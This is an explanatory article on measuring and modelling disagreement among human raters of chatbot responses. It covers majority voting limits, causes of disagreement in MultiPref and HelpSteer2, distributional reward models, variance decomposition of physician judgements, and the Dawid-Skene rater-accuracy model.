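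Like-minded raters who pick the better response 84% of the time would also have an alpha of 0.45. The two pools respond very differently to extra votes, however. The table shows how often the majority verdict matches the view of a given group:

| Votes per pair | Like-minded raters | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 85% |

Votes from the divided pool never exceed 85%, because on opposed pairs the majority is equally likely to favor either response. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal this limit, and gives a reliability of 0.89 for the share of ten votes that each response receives. On the opposed pairs, that share is reliably near 50%, which describes neither group's opinion.

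If one group makes up 60% of the pool, its preferred response gets 58% of the votes on opposed pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of 0.3, compared with 2.2 on the shared pairs. This small gap always favours the larger group, so a language model trained hard enough on these rewards will give everyone the answers that group prefers.

### What divides raters of chatbot answers

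Zhang and colleagues argue that real preference data contain a lot of this second kind of disagreement. They read pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters disagreed and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. The categories' shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
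| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. For example, two people may reasonably differ over whether a question about necklaces should get an answer of 53 words or 356.

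Their table also includes disagreements that expertise should settle. In 14% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones, a response contained an error that raters may have missed or judged differently. Both percentages are rough. If they are based on the 50 pairs per dataset that three of the researchers classified independently, their margins of error are about 10 and 12 percentage points. The researchers agreed moderately on the full set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

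The classification also has no comparison group. Responses often differ in length even when raters agree, so a difference in length may not be why raters divided on a pair. Division also does not show that raters have different tastes. If four like-minded raters each had a label accuracy of 84%, they would fail to agree unanimously on half of all pairs. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition of a divided pair, but some of their cases probably involve raters who would have answered differently on another day. Classifying the pairs on which raters agreed in the same way, and having raters label some pairs again, would show how much of the 75% is due to taste.

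### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model should ideally give similar rewards to two responses that divide raters, whatever the reason for their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 other pairs from it. A model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores gave the two responses rewards that differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on divided pairs. On pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, it was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed on a winner.

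Training on every label instead of the majority verdict did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the gap between rewards identifies pairs that divided raters. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

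Their alternative predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, so the difference between two responses' rewards also has a distribution. Fixed thresholds divide that distribution into a tie, a slight preference and a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each category matches the labels that raters gave. A second version predicts how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

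| Reward model | Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Mean and variance | MultiPref | 66.4% | 0.615 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | HelpSteer2 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | HelpSteer2 | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best new model beats the Bradley-Terry model at finding divided pairs, by 0.16 on MultiPref and 0.17 on HelpSteer2, but none of the new models is noticeably better at predicting which response a rater will choose. An AUROC of 0.65 is too low to trust for a single pair, but it may be enough to decide which pairs deserve extra labels or special treatment in training. A large variance means only that labels differ, possibly because of taste, ignorance or carelessness, and you can't tell from it which raters hold which view.

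### Agreement within and between groups

A team that suspects a divide should first compute agreement separately for rater pairings within each group and between groups. The algebra for self-agreement applies here too, with groups in place of individual raters. If a share P of one group and a share Q of the other would pick response A, then:

mean agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (P − Q)²

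Averaged over all pairs, the gap in the two-group example is 82 − 62.8 = 19.2 points. This equals 0.3 × 0.8², because the groups' shares differ by 0.8 on the 30% of pairs where they are opposed. With 300 pairs for each kind of agreement, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so a team would easily detect the gap.

Each pair needs at least two labels from each group, as in MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of MultiPref's four labels on each pair come from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Each pair therefore provides one comparison between experts, one between crowdworkers and four across the groups.

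The method fails if the team chooses the wrong groups. Sorting raters by country won't reveal a divide between people who like short answers and people who like long ones. The team can instead find groups from the labels, since raters who think alike agree more often, but two raters need to have labeled roughly 100 of the same pairs before 82% agreement can be told apart from 63%. Large pools with rotating raters rarely provide that much overlap, but having everyone label the same 100 pairs would.

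A gap between two groups also doesn't show whether anyone is mistaken. It can arise because the groups have different values or because some pairs mislead novices but not experts. One test is to show both groups the relevant fact or the expert's reason, then have them label new pairs of the same kind with that information available. If the gap closes, the cause was probably knowledge. The expert's choices on the new pairs should be hidden, since raters may defer to them.

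A third possible cause is that the groups understand a word in the guidelines, such as "helpful", differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for this with differential item functioning, a method from the design of exams and questionnaires. It compares members of two groups who respond similarly overall to see whether they respond differently to a particular item. This requires several items for each quality and the identity of every rater. If the groups read the guidelines differently, the team should rewrite them before considering a separate reward model for each group.

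### Splitting disagreement into variance components

Generalizability theory extends the analysis of variance behind the ICC to several sources of disagreement at once. A team first estimates how much variance each source contributes, then predicts how reliable the labels would be with more raters, more groups or repeated labels. In the two-group example, the three alphas already give the main components:

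| Source | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Views that both groups share | Alpha between groups | 26% |
| Views that differ by group | Alpha within groups − alpha between groups | 38% |
| Individual opinions and wavering | 1 − alpha within groups | 36% |

The last component, disagreement within groups, can be split into inconsistency and lasting differences of opinion only if raters label the same items more than once. If raters agree with themselves 82% of the time, the same rate at which they agree with others in their group, all of this disagreement comes from inconsistency. If they agree with themselves 100% of the time, all of it comes from lasting differences of opinion between individuals.

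An analysis can only separate the sources of variance that its model includes. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a chatbot's response met a given criterion. They attributed 2.4% of the variance to differences in the physicians' leniency, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to a residual. Their model has no term for the individual case (one criterion applied to one response), so the residual includes real differences between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't, as well as disagreement between physicians. The 81.8% is therefore not the share of judgements on which physicians disagree.

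Other figures in the study allow a rough correction. Two physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate. Here that is 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves roughly 58% for individual judgements and wavering. The remaining 23 or so percentage points of the residual are real differences between cases. Alpha for the same labels would be about 0.38.

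Because the leniency component is small, correcting for harsh and lenient physicians would hardly help. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared cases by the kind of uncertainty that other physicians had identified in the prompt. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Clearer prompts might therefore prevent some disagreement that looks like a difference of medical opinion, although this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance.

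### Estimating each rater's accuracy

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error without an answer key. As Fleisig and colleagues note, many later methods build on it. A common way to fit it has four steps:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with these answers.
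3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For binary choices with names assigned by coin toss, one accuracy per rater is usually enough. Three raters show why an answer key isn't necessary. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, then for raters i and j:

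2 × agreement − 1 = (2q_i − 1)(2q_j − 1)

Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the other two on 74% of pairs, while they agree with each other on 68%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48 for the first two pairings and 0.36 for the third. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2q_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so rater 1's accuracy is 90%. The other two each have an accuracy of 80%. When both disagree with rater 1, the odds are 16 to 9 in their favour, because (0.8 / 0.2)² = 16 and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If rater 1's accuracy were 95%, the odds would be 19 to 16 in rater 1's favour.

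The model needs at least three raters whose pairs overlap, and enough labels from each to estimate their accuracy. It also needs most raters to be right, which is harder to meet. In the earlier example of novices and one expert, if many novices label each pair and a fifth of the pairs are misleading, the model treats the novices' majority verdict as the truth. It then estimates the expert's accuracy at 77% and the novices' at 83%, when the true figures are 95% and 71%. Weighting the votes by these estimates would make the novices' shared mistakes harder to overturn.

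Different values cause a similar failure, because the model assumes one right answer per pair. If the two groups in the earlier example make up 60% and 40% of the pool, the model treats the larger group's view as correct on pairs where the groups disagree. It estimates the accuracy of the larger group's members at 90% and the smaller group's at 66%, although members of both groups apply their own group's view equally carefully.

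A team can reduce the first problem by having experts label a random sample of pairs and treating those answers as known in the model. The model also needs to let each rater's accuracy vary by type of pair, since a single accuracy per rater would still treat a novice as equally dependable on easy and misleading questions. For the second problem, the team can fit the model separately to each group to estimate what that group prefers. The team still has to decide how much weight each group's preferences should get, and defend that decision, because no model of rater error can determine the weights.
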